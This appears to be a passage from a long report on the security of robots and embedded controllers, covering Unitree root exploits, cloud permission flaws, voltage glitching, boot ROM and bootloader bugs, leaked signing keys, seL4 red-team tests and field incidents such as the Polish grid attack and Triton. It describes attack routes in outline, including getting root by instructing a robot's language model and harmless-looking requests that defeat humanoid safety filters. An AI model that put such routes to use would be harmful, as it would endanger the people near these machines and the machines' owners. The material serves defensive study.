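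That same week, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two more routes to root access on the Go2, which Laflamme and a colleague had found in seven days of work on a robot they had bought. In one software version, the robot's internal messaging system accepted program code without a login. In a later version, the pair altered the ready-made movement blocks in the phone app's database, and the robot ran whatever was in them. In both cases, the planted code started when someone pressed certain buttons on the robot's handheld controller. The code therefore stayed in place after the attacker left, and the owner could trigger it by accident.

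### From Bluetooth to the legs

Six months later Laflamme published an attack called UniBLEed on the G1 EDU, a separate model of the humanoid. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. The flaws affected firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and gave him root access to the locomotion computer, which controls the motors, camera and speaker.

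The shorter of his two routes started from the robot's network. Users can upload documents to the G1's chatbot as background knowledge. The chatbot barely checked the names of these files, so an attacker could place one in a folder whose contents another program runs with root access. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), the whole attack takes five messages and requires no login.

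The Bluetooth attack took more steps because Unitree's robots no longer all relied on one shared key. Each G1 EDU had its own key, which it would give to any nearby device, but in an encrypted form that only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the service would do this for anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot.

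With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings to make it join a network he controlled. He then exploited a classic programming error in the Bluetooth software, which did not check whether incoming data fitted into the memory set aside for it. The robot's operating system places programs at random positions in memory to make such attacks harder, but Laflamme used the chatbot flaw to find the position.

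The official records rate both flaws as high severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives the network route 8.7 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) gives the Bluetooth route 7.7. The second record states that the attacker needs no credentials, which is slightly simplified because the original attack required a Unitree account, though anyone could open one for free.

Laflamme wrote that an attacker could replace the robot's image-recognition models or plant a backdoor in them, change how it moves, and switch off collision detection. He puts the robot's weight at about 90 pounds (41 kg). He did not demonstrate these attacks, but they are plausible for someone with root access to that computer. If an attacker can switch off collision detection from there, it is not an isolated safety function that would limit the damage from malware.

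Unitree handled this report much better than the previous year's. It added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before publication, and paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two attacks. The check blocks his original method, but an attacker who already has a robot's key, or who gets into the owner's account, can still use the remaining flaws. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not find a firmware version confirmed to fix them. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version should block the attack. Laflamme had not checked this himself.

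### Can an infection spread from robot to robot?

Both UniPwn and UniBLEed are "wormable", meaning an infected robot could search for others in Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Makris and Finisterre described this possibility for UniPwn but reported no test of it. Laflamme tested this kind of spread on two G1 robots in the same room.

His test shows that one G1 can infect another, but not how far an infection would spread. Suppose an infected robot comes within range of n vulnerable robots before someone cleans it, and infects a share p of them. On average it infects R = n·p others, and an outbreak can keep growing only while R is above 1. In a warehouse with 20 vulnerable robots and p = 0.5, R starts at 10. If most owners have one robot at home and only one in fifty ever brings it near another, n is 0.02 and the infection dies out almost at once. The test used only two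 robots in one room, which is not enough to estimate n or p for a real fleet.

The cloud fix also stopped the version of the worm that Laflamme tested, because the infected robot relied on Unitree's service to open the next robot's key.

An attacker who can command robots through the maker's servers can reach them even when they are far apart. In a talk for the German hacker association CCC, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also got root access by giving instructions to a robot's language model.

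### No login, or the wrong permissions

Attackers can take over some robots without malware. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Spanish researchers found that in version 5.5.0 of its control app, anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without a login. From there, an intruder could watch the camera feeds, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and trigger the emergency stop.

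A related flaw could let a modified app join a live session unnoticed. Another could let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep him from regaining control. Modern Robotics reported on 4 December 2026 that no fix was known. The attacker has to get onto the robot's Wi-Fi first, so protecting that network is very important for a military robot.

In Shark home vacuums, the fault lay in the permissions on the manufacturer's servers rather than in the owners' Wi-Fi. The researcher who extracted the certificate from a Shark vacuum tested it on two machines he owned and took control of the second remotely. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. SharkNinja fixed the permissions in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had exploited them.

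DJI's Romo vacuum had a similar fault. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who also examined the Eilik companion robot, was trying to steer his own Romo with a game controller when he found that its credentials also gave him access to the cameras, microphones and floor plans of about 7,000 others. The vacuums were running DJI's unaltered software, so a check of their firmware would have found no tampering.

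### Causes and effects compared

| Case | Main cause | Where the attacker has to be | What the attack reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB arm, 2017 | Software flaws, unsigned firmware | On the robot's network | Movement; the arm drew a line 2 mm off |
| Akerbeltz, 2019 | Unpatched software flaws | At a USB port or on the local network | The controller and its safety settings |
| UniPwn, 2025 | Shared key, unchecked input | In Bluetooth range | The computer that runs movement |
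| CVE-2026-1442 | Unsigned updates | Anywhere he can deliver an update file | Potentially the whole operating system |
| UniBLEed, 2026 | Missing ownership check in the cloud, unchecked input | In Bluetooth range or on the robot's network | The computer that runs movement |
| Vision 60, 2026 | No login | On the robot's Wi-Fi | Steering, cameras and emergency stop |
| Shark, 2026 | Cloud permissions | Anywhere | Remote commands, camera, map and Wi-Fi password |
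| DJI Romo, 2026 | Cloud permissions | Anywhere | Mainly cameras, microphones and floor plans |

In the robot arms and the Unitree robots, the attacks reached the computer that decides how the machine moves. With the vacuums, the main harm was to privacy, partly because a slow, light machine can't do much damage. Only the ABB experiment deliberately made a robot move wrongly and measured the result. The Unitree researchers showed root access but didn't demonstrate most of the physical consequences, which could be dangerous to test on a 41 kg robot.

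A signature check would have stopped the forged Unitree updates and made it harder to change the ABB controller permanently, but it would not have kept out UniPwn or UniBLEed, because both exploited flaws in Unitree's genuine software.

Giving each robot its own key provides limited protection if the cloud service does not check whether a user or device is authorized for that particular robot. Neither Shark's nor Unitree's service did this. Shark's vacuums had individual certificates, but the service let someone use one machine's certificate to command another. Unitree's G1 EDU had individual keys, but the service gave a robot's key to people who did not own it.

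Such a check is quick to add. Unitree and SharkNinja changed their own servers, which protected every connected machine without any action by the owners. Flaws in the robots' firmware take longer to fix because the maker has to write and test an update and each robot has to install it. An open database of robot flaws launched in December 2026 listed confirmed fixes for only 127 of its 255 robot-specific entries.

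## Tests of code signing and isolation themselves

In 2023 a team from the Technical University of Berlin got past the secure boot of a Tesla's entertainment computer by briefly disturbing the power supply of the processor that checks signatures. Tesla had been signing firmware for nearly seven years by then. The team did not forge a signature, and the signature algorithm worked as it should.

### A check that the chip skips

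A signature check ends in a decision to continue if the values match and stop if they don't. The processor makes this decision in a few instructions, which work reliably only while the supply voltage stays within limits. In voltage fault injection, or glitching, an attacker attaches wires to the circuit board and disturbs the voltage just as the chip reaches the decision. The chip may then skip an instruction or misread a result, and run software that should have failed the check.

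The Berlin team attacked the AMD Secure Processor, a small core that serves as the root of trust for Tesla's third-generation entertainment computer. Tom's Hardware's *Unpatchable AMD Chip Flaw Unlocks Paid Tesla Feature Upgrades* reports that the attack required connections to the power supply and the memory chip that stores the start-up firmware, among other connections. The attack gave the researchers root access, and Halfacree (2023), in *Researchers Find an "Unpatchable" Jailbreak for Cloning Teslas, Unlocking Paywalled Features*, quotes them as saying that their changes survived restarts and updates. HotHardware's *AMD Chip Flaw Allows Free Tesla Paid Car Features And It's Unpatchable* reports that they could also extract a secret key that identifies the car to Tesla's internal network. The key is unique to each car, so breaking into one car doesn't give access to others.

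The researchers described their equipment as low-cost and off-the-shelf, while AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* says an attacker needs specialised hardware and physical access. These descriptions can both be true if the hardware is a cheap circuit board that someone has programmed for glitching. The expertise is harder to acquire than the equipment, and Yang notes in *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Features via Firmware Patching and Voltage Glitching* that the team had studied AMD's security mechanisms before it turned to Tesla.

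In December 2023, researchers from the same university presented a glitching attack on the Autopilot computer, which runs Tesla's learned models. They got root access and extracted code, camera recordings and another key unique to the hardware. Their tools cost about 600 euros, according to Der Spiegel.

Most glitches fail, so the attacker restarts the chip and tries again. Suppose one try in 2,000 works and each takes 3 seconds. The attacker succeeds after 100 minutes on average. If the start-up code makes the check twice and the attacker has to glitch each one separately, the chance per try falls to one in 4 million and the average wait rises to about 139 days. Random delays before each check make the wait even longer. But a maker can't add these measures to a boot ROM it has already shipped.

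### Flaws in the start-up code

Nobody can change a boot ROM after the chip is made, which prevents tampering but also prevents repairs. In June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) lists the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11 series as affected. A similar flaw from 2019, checkm8, affected the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X.

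The cause is in the USB controller, which stores incoming packets in a small area of memory during start-up. After three packets, the controller moves its writing position back by a fixed amount. If the packets were shorter than the USB standard allows, the position moves back too far, and later packets overwrite memory used by the boot ROM's program. The older A11 is unaffected because its software resets the position after each packet, and chips from the A14 on restrict where the controller can write.

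Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that the attacker must physically have the phone, put it into a recovery mode and connect a small microcontroller board. Such boards cost a few dollars. The attack doesn't directly compromise the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's keys. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) recommends newer hardware as the most effective remedy. It is reasonable to expect someone to replace a seven-year-old phone, but much less reasonable to expect a factory to replace a robot arm of the same age.

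Robot computers have had the same problem. A boot ROM flaw that became public in 2018 affected Nvidia's Tegra X1, which the company also sold on its Jetson TX1 boards for robots and drones. Exploiting this flaw also required a USB connection.

Makers can repair flaws in the next stage, the bootloader, though slowly. The Hacker News' *Six New U-Boot Flaws Could Let Malicious Images Crash Devices* (2026) reports flaws that Binarly, a firmware security company, found in U-Boot, a bootloader common in embedded systems. A bootloader has to read part of a file to find its signature, so it handles an attacker's data before any check. All six flaws occur at this point. Four only crash the device, and two could let the attacker's code run. Most of the faulty code had been in U-Boot since 2013.

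To exploit these flaws, an attacker has to put a malicious file where the bootloader will read it, which usually takes physical access or extensive rights on the device. But the same Binarly researcher had earlier shown that someone with remote access to the management interface of certain Supermicro servers could install a malicious file through the normal update process, without physical access. On a robot, the more likely attack is for malware that already has root access to use the flaws to survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

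U-Boot's developers accepted the repairs in June 2026, too late for the July release, and scheduled the next release for October. Each device maker then has to build its own update. Servers have the same delay. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that a repair to EDK II, the open-source code beneath most server firmware, could take months to reach machines in use.

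### Private keys that were public

Code signing works only if nobody but the maker has the private key. In 2022 a programmer who writes as greenluigi1 wanted to run his own software on the entertainment system of his 2021 Hyundai Ioniq. He extracted the public key from the car's firmware, searched for it on the web and found it in a programming tutorial, which also printed the matching private key as an example for beginners. He used that key to sign his own update and installed it from a USB stick.

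Large PC makers have made much the same mistake. Binarly reported in July 2024 that hundreds of models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel, Supermicro and others relied on test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which a firmware supplier had meant the manufacturers to replace. Someone had already published the private half of one such key on GitHub. In 2023 thieves who had broken into the computer maker MSI published its signing keys for the firmware of 57 products. They also published keys for Intel's Boot Guard. MSI couldn't replace those keys with an update, because Boot Guard stores the key's fingerprint in fuses that can't be rewritten.

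An attacker can get a leaked key for almost nothing and use it to sign software that every machine trusting the key will accept, though he still needs a way to deliver the software. If the public key is stored in ordinary firmware, the maker can replace it through an update signed with the old key, but the update has to reach each machine before an attacker uses the same method to install his own key.

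### Checking one file and running another

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes Caliptra as an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Outsiders can examine its design, which is rarely true of the equivalent part in a robot, though Caliptra isn't made for cars or robots. In December 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had found a flaw in Caliptra.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own implicit rules, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that a bug in the Caliptra root of trust could make it run unverified firmware after an update, and that Caliptra's developers had patched the bug by the time of publication.

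NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) probably describes the same bug, although the record names no finder. During an update, Caliptra checked the new firmware in one area of memory and then copied it into its own memory, without making sure that the first area was protected. An attacker could present genuine firmware for the check and replace it before the copy. Caliptra would still report the genuine firmware's hash, so a remote inspection would not detect the replacement.

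To do this, the attacker must already control the firmware of a neighbouring microcontroller on the same chip, which is why the record rates the severity at only 5.6 out of 10. He may not need physical access, and could repeat the attack on any machine where he controls that firmware. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists affected builds from February and March 2026. The faulty code is in Caliptra's ROM, so the patch protects chips that manufacturers make from the corrected design, but any chip they had already made with the old version would keep the flaw.

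Claude found the bug by reviewing the source code, with no special tools. In Anthropic's test on 21 old bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one this way and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may remember some of these bugs from their training data. Of the nine bugs that none of the models recognised when asked, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. Subtle mistakes in a root of trust are therefore getting easier to find, both for its makers and for attackers.

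### Root access inside a helicopter

In 2013, a red team took over the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had hired the team to play the attacker. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter. The team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the HACMS project that then rebuilt the software.

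The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. The mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux, so an attacker who broke into any part of the program had access to all of it. Boeing put the seL4 kernel underneath the software and divided the program into partitions, each with its own memory. The camera software stayed on Linux in one partition, where the engineers expected it to have security holes. Encryption and command handling moved to other partitions.

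DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team then spent six weeks attacking the new version and failed. DARPA next gave the team access to the camera partition, to simulate a successful attack on the old software. The attackers had root access in that partition and all the source code and documentation, but they couldn't get out of it. In February 2017 they tried again during a flight with people on board. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes a second attack route, a virus delivered through the USB port that the helicopter uses to store flight data. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter flew its course normally.

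In August 2021, DARPA also brought the project's small test drone to the hacker conference DEF CON for a public hacking attempt. Gernot Heiser (2021), a leader of the seL4 work, wrote that nobody there defeated the kernel's protection.

#### What the proof covers

The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and a computer has checked the proof that they do what their specification says. Further proofs build on this one. The most important for containing malware is called integrity. Let P(c) be everything that the system's policy allows component c to change. If c takes any step at all, and the system goes from state s to state s′, then

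s′(o) = s(o) for every object o not in P(c)

Root access to the Linux system in the camera partition doesn't add anything to P(c), and another proof establishes that c can never gain more authority than the policy gives it. The proofs have limits, though:

- They assume that the hardware behaves as specified. A voltage glitch can violate that assumption.
- They assume a correct configuration. The program that sets up the partitions has a proof too, but for a detailed model of it and not for its actual code.
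- They leave out timing channels, in which one partition learns a secret from how long something takes in another.
- They cover the kernel and not the whole aircraft. The engineers had to trust the encryption component, and they excluded radio jamming from the start.

The published accounts come from DARPA and the people who built the system, who all had reason to present it well. But the test conditions favoured the attackers, and few commercial products have faced a comparable test. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* gives the cost of the aircraft part of the programme as 18 million US dollars over four and a half years. Other makers can use the resulting tools without paying for that research again, and once a maker has divided up its software, every machine in the fleet can run the same version. Dividing up the software is still a lot of work, and on the test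 drone the team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines.

Like gateways, partitions don't help much against a harmful message in the correct format. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the HACMS autopilot's guarantee about incoming commands covered only malformed ones. On the helicopter, the camera partition could set a point on the ground for the aircraft to circle, so the mission software had to check whatever that partition sent. In the delivery robot, the learned model would be in the equivalent partition, and its output steers the robot constantly, so something outside the partition has to check each movement.

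### Ordinary requests that defeat a safety filter

For humanoids, that check may be a safety filter, a program between the movement planner and the motors. It passes a command through unchanged while the robot is far enough from obstacles, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that satisfies a safety rule. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made seven such filters fail without malware or false sensor data.

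The attacker is an ordinary user of a robot that serves several people, perhaps a visitor in a hospital. He knows which filter the robot uses and its settings, for instance from taking apart an identical robot. He also knows where the obstacles are and what the robot's current task is. He only asks the robot to do another task first. The extra task is harmless and the robot completes it, but it leaves the arms in a position or moving at a speed that makes the original task go wrong.

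The filters can fail in two opposite ways. As a simplified example, suppose an arm is 4 cm from a shelf and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s. If the filter demands a deceleration of only 2 m/s², the arm needs 6.25 cm to stop, so it hits the shelf while obeying the filter. At 4 m/s² it would need only 3.1 cm. But if the motors can manage just 3 m/s² in that posture, no permitted command meets the demand. The researchers write this second condition as

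γ = C − D − L

where C is the most the motors can do to reduce the danger, D is the reduction that the filter demands, and L is how fast the danger grows from the robot's existing motion. If γ is negative, the filter has no solution. C depends on posture, and in one test it dropped suddenly when the part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow. Raising the filter's demand first prevented the collision and then, above a certain value, brought it back.

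These filters calculate only the next step, so they can also steer the robot into a position with no safe way out. The proof behind Synergistic Simplex assumes that such positions never arise.

#### How often it worked

The researchers first searched in simulation for one case where each filter failed, choosing both the extra request and the position of one obstacle, and found one for all seven. They then tried one case per filter on a real Unitree G1, and all seven failed as they had in simulation. The tests used only the upper body and stationary obstacles, partly because a collision could have ruined a robot and cost $50,000.

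A larger simulation used scenarios in which the researchers already knew an attack existed. Their search program, SIREN, tried 125 requests per scenario, which took about an hour, and 65.5% of them succeeded, compared with 35.2% of random requests. According to the abstract, SIREN found three times as many attacks as random search, but the paper's counts, 3,277 and 1,760, give a ratio of 1.86. The text also gives the number of scenarios as 35, but the percentages fit the 40 in the results table.

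A hospital can't use these percentages to estimate how likely an attack is. An attack could count as a success if the robot got stuck without hitting anything, and the researchers don't know how many real rooms and tasks allow an attack. They also assumed that the robot accepts new tasks in the middle of a job, and left out errors in its perception. The filters are still in trials and aren't standard in the software of humanoids on sale. An attacker could apply what he learns about a filter to every robot with the same settings, but he would have to repeat the search for each room and task.

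Bao and colleagues' simplest proposed fix is to forbid new tasks from interrupting scheduled ones. This makes it harder for an attacker to time a request, but also makes the robot less flexible. They also suggest filters that adjust their settings to the task, and a monitor that stops the robot on contact, provided that stopping doesn't make it fall over. A full solution would have to guarantee that a safe command will still exist later, which remains an open research problem.

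### With and without the device in hand

| Test | Cost to the attacker | Access | Does it spread to a fleet? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitching of Tesla computers | Cheap parts, expert work | The circuit board | No, one computer at a time | New chips |
| usbliter8 | A board for a few dollars | The phone's USB port | No, one phone at a time | New chips |
| U-Boot flaws | Low, as examples are public | The device, or extensive rights on it | Possibly, through an update channel | An update from each maker |
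| Leaked signing keys | Almost nothing | Any way to deliver software | Yes | A new key, unless it is in fuses |
| Caliptra | Unknown, but needs an earlier break-in | Firmware of a neighbouring microcontroller | Possibly | Corrected ROM in new chips |
| HACMS | Six weeks of expert work, then a free foothold | Root access in one partition | The attack failed | None needed |
| *Not an Accident* | About an hour of computing, plus study of the filter | Permission to give the robot tasks | Partly, with a new search for each place | No interruptions, better filters |

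In these tests, nobody defeated a signature check remotely without either the maker's private key or considerable control over the device. Only people with physical access to the hardware broke the root of trust in Tesla's computers and Apple's boot ROM. The seL4 partitions held even against attackers with root access in a neighboring partition, although DARPA didn't report any test in which the attackers could glitch the chip. By contrast, a user with no special access could defeat the safety filters.

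Remote attackers usually have easier routes than these. Modern Robotics reports that only 8 of the 1,134 flaws assessed for the open database of robot and AI weaknesses required someone to touch the hardware.

The need for physical access still protects a delivery robot less than a server in a locked room, because a thief can pick the robot up from the pavement and spend a month glitching it at home. The risk to the rest of the fleet then depends largely on whether the robots share a key, as Unitree's did in 2025.

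## Incidents in the field and counts of known flaws

Attackers in the field have mostly used simpler methods than the researchers who glitch chips. On 29 December 2025, someone logged in to controllers at wind and solar farms across Poland, using passwords unchanged since installation, and loaded firmware that stopped the controllers from starting. The controllers ran no AI models, but cars and robots depend on very similar small computers.

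### Thirty wind and solar farms

According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national response teams, the attack hit at least 30 farms, targeting the substation that connects each one to the grid. These substations usually have no staff, so engineers connect to them remotely through a device that also serves as the firewall. At every farm, this device was reachable from the internet and allowed logins with only a password.

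CERT Polska couldn't establish exactly how the attacker got past the firewalls, because the attacker reset them all at the end and most of the logs were lost. Some of the firewalls had been vulnerable to attack through known flaws for long periods. Companies in the industry also tend to use the same accounts at many sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several farms.

Inside the substations, he damaged five kinds of device:

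| Device | Way in | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi controllers that link the substation to the grid operator | Default account | Loaded corrupted firmware |
| Mikronika controllers with the same job | Default password with root access | Deleted all the files |
| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Built-in account with a default password | Deleted files the relay needs to start |
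| Windows computers that display the substation's status | Default administrator password | Ran a wiper, which is malware that destroys files |
| Moxa converters between network and serial cables | Default password | Reset them, then changed the password and network address |

He had automated at least part of this. The damage followed the order of network addresses, and when an attempt failed at one address, the devices after it in that part of the network escaped damage. Some Windows computers survived because they had a different password, which he tried and failed to guess.

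The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attacker had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Even losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

### A signature check that nobody had switched on

The attacker crudely forged the Hitachi firmware by taking a genuine file and putting 240 meaningless bytes at the point where the program starts, which made each controller crash and restart repeatedly. The forged file's version number was 13.5.3, which none of the farms used, so the attacker had probably obtained the original elsewhere and prepared the forgery in advance.

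Hitachi had offered a signature check since version 13.2.1, but customers had to switch it on. CERT Polska found four firmware versions at the farms. Only the newest included the check, and none of the controllers running it had the check switched on. Even with the check on, an attacker could have bypassed it through a known flaw, which Hitachi fixed in version 13.7.7, a later version than any installed at the farms.

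The check would therefore have helped only at farms with the newest of those versions, and only against an attacker who didn't know about the flaw. A new password would have blocked this login on every version. It would also have protected the Mikronika controllers. The attacker deleted existing files there and installed nothing, so a signature check on updates would have made no difference. Secure boot can detect that files are missing but can't restore them.

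### Two heat and power plants

On the same day, the attacker tried to destroy the data of a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Someone had been exploring its network since March 2025, though CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that this was the same intruder. By December the attacker controlled the administrator accounts for the company's Windows computers and used them to distribute the wiper.

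The antivirus software didn't recognise the file, but the company also had endpoint security software, which monitors what programs do while they run and had put decoy files on the computers. When the wiper began to change the decoys, the endpoint software stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attacker tried again that day with a slightly different version and failed again. Industrial controllers rarely have comparable protection. Limes Security's *PLC2Shell* (2026) describes them as having little or no security monitoring of their own.

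A third wiper attack that day hit a manufacturing company. CERT Polska believes a language model wrote the malware's file-overwriting code. Its method was apparently meant to be faster than overwriting each file completely, but it was slower.

An attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came to light later. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces this attack to one of the wind farms. The farm's mobile router had a SIM card for a private mobile network run by the grid operator. The operator let any device on this network contact any other, so the attacker could search the network from the farm. The attacker found a WAGO controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, and used it to enter the plant's own network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that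 used a private mobile network in this way.

The attacker spent a week exploring the network. On the morning of 29 December he connected to three Siemens controllers, and staff then found that they were in stop mode and locked with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the controllers, loaded their backups and kept supplying heat and electricity, although the attacker was still in the network when they began. Finally, he damaged the WAGO controller so badly that a factory reset couldn't restore it.

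Stop mode is an ordinary function of these controllers, and a stopped controller keeps its genuine firmware, so there is no altered code for code signing to reject. The missing safeguard was a check on who may give the command.

CERT Polska found that the attacker's servers and hacked routers largely match those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and the FBI has linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The wiper resembles tools used by Sandworm, another Russian group, but not closely enough for the team to attribute it to that group.

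### Warm refrigerators

Attackers did even more with ordinary functions in October 2026, when they changed the settings of refrigeration controllers, mainly in French supermarkets. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* reports up to 700 affected sites, spoiled food and some fires. A second wave in early November reached retailers in at least 12 European countries.

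The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới gives more detail, much of it from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. In one account, the attackers lengthened the defrosting cycle from one hour to eight. Some units reached about 50 °C, and ANSSI recorded at least 15 fires. Investigators attributed the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

ANSSI's director told the French Senate that the attacks were possible because controllers were connected directly to the internet with weak passwords. He said the attackers hadn't used the published software flaws that some outside analysts had linked to the attacks. The attackers needed no malware on the controllers, because they only changed a setting that a shop manager can change. A separate thermostat with a fixed upper limit that nobody can adjust over the network would have prevented most of the damage. An envelope monitor in a robot works on the same principle.

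### Triton, malware for a safety controller

In 2017 attackers put malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, made by Schneider Electric under the name Triconex, monitor quantities such as pressure and temperature and shut the plant down if one leaves its permitted range, but they do not run the plant. Each has three processors that make the same calculation and vote on the result. The controllers serve the same purpose in the plant as a safety processor does in a robot, and their design did not keep the malware out.

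The attackers moved through the company's network to a Windows computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Every Triconex controller has a physical key switch and accepts a new program only when the key is in the programming position, where staff had left it. The malware, later named Triton, sent its own code over the normal programming connection and used a previously unknown firmware flaw to gain full control. It could then read and change the controller's memory regardless of the key's position.

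The attack was discovered partly by luck. In August 2017 a comparison between the three processors failed, the controllers went into their safe state, and the plant shut down. The security company FireEye investigated and concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident. Like lockstep, comparing the processors would not have detected identical malware on all three.

Nobody was hurt, and the attackers' exact aim is unknown. Having taken over the safety controllers, they could have pushed the plant beyond its limits without the safety system intervening. In 2022 US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack.

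Triton is the best argument against relying on a separate safety processor, but it applies only where another computer can write to that processor. The controllers had their own hardware and sensors and could shut the plant down themselves. However, another computer could write to them, and the main barrier was a key switch that had been left in the position that allowed this. If someone had turned the key back after the last maintenance job, this version of Triton could not have installed itself. A robot maker who sends over-the-air updates to the safety processor has only signatures, with no key switch, and so depends on them much more heavily.

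The earlier Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached Iranian centrifuge controllers in a similar way, through Windows computers with Siemens programming software. It changed the speed of the motors while showing operators readings recorded during normal operation. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Code signing didn't stop it on the Windows computers either, because some of its files carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

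### Cars that would not start in Russia

On 26 January 2026 the servers of Delta, a Russian company that sells alarms for homes, businesses and cars, went down. Delta confirmed a large cyberattack and blamed an unnamed hostile state. The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted* cites Russian press reports that customers couldn't unlock their cars or switch off the alarms. Some described engines stopping while the car was moving. The Record could not verify these reports.

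*Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) leaves open whether the attack was a flood of traffic, a wiper or ransomware. Delta's marketing director said that restoring backups was taking time, which fits damaged servers better than a flood of traffic, since a flood leaves the data intact. Nobody has reported malware in the cars. An alarm that needs authorisation from a remote server can immobilise a car when that server fails for any reason.

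Two months earlier, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working, though no attack has been confirmed. Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025) dates the rise in service calls to 28 November. Cars wouldn't start, or stalled immediately after starting. The trouble came from a factory-fitted alarm and tracking unit that communicates by satellite. Some owners got their cars going again by restarting the unit, and others by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours.

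A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said it was possible that someone had disabled the cars deliberately, but no evidence of this had emerged, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars*. Porsche said the system was a Russia-specific version for which the parent company was not responsible, and that other markets had no such problem, according to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*. A lost satellite connection, a fault in an ageing unit and sabotage could all produce these symptoms. Porsche had stopped delivering cars to Russia in 2022, which is a reason to suspect a political motive but not evidence of one.

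### Updates that disabled machines

Makers' mistakes have disabled more of their customers' computers than any attack described here. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its software on Windows computers. The file made the software check a 21st input value when there were only 20, so the software read memory it shouldn't have. Because the software ran deep inside the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer, which then crashed again at each restart.

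Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. For the owners, the result was hard to distinguish from a malware attack.

Something similar happened to cars in October 2025, when Jeep sent an over-the-air update to some of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. The update installed normally, but the cars then lost drive power, in some cases on the road. Some owners reported losing power at motorway speed. Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, withdrew the update and sent out a corrected version within days.

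Neither event involved an intruder, and a signature check could not have prevented either, because the files came from the companies entitled to send them. They suggest what an attacker with a maker's update server and signing keys could do. The attacker in Poland had to get into each substation, while CrowdStrike reached millions of machines in little over an hour. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such files in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few computers first. Staged release would also limit a malicious update, provided the attacker can't change the schedule and the malware doesn't stay dormant until every machine has it.

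### Counts of known flaws

Because incidents are rare, many people turn to lists of known flaws instead. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use directly to gain access to a system. Such a flaw can exist for years without anyone attacking it.

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a new database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics reports its first results, from data up to 16 November:

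| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
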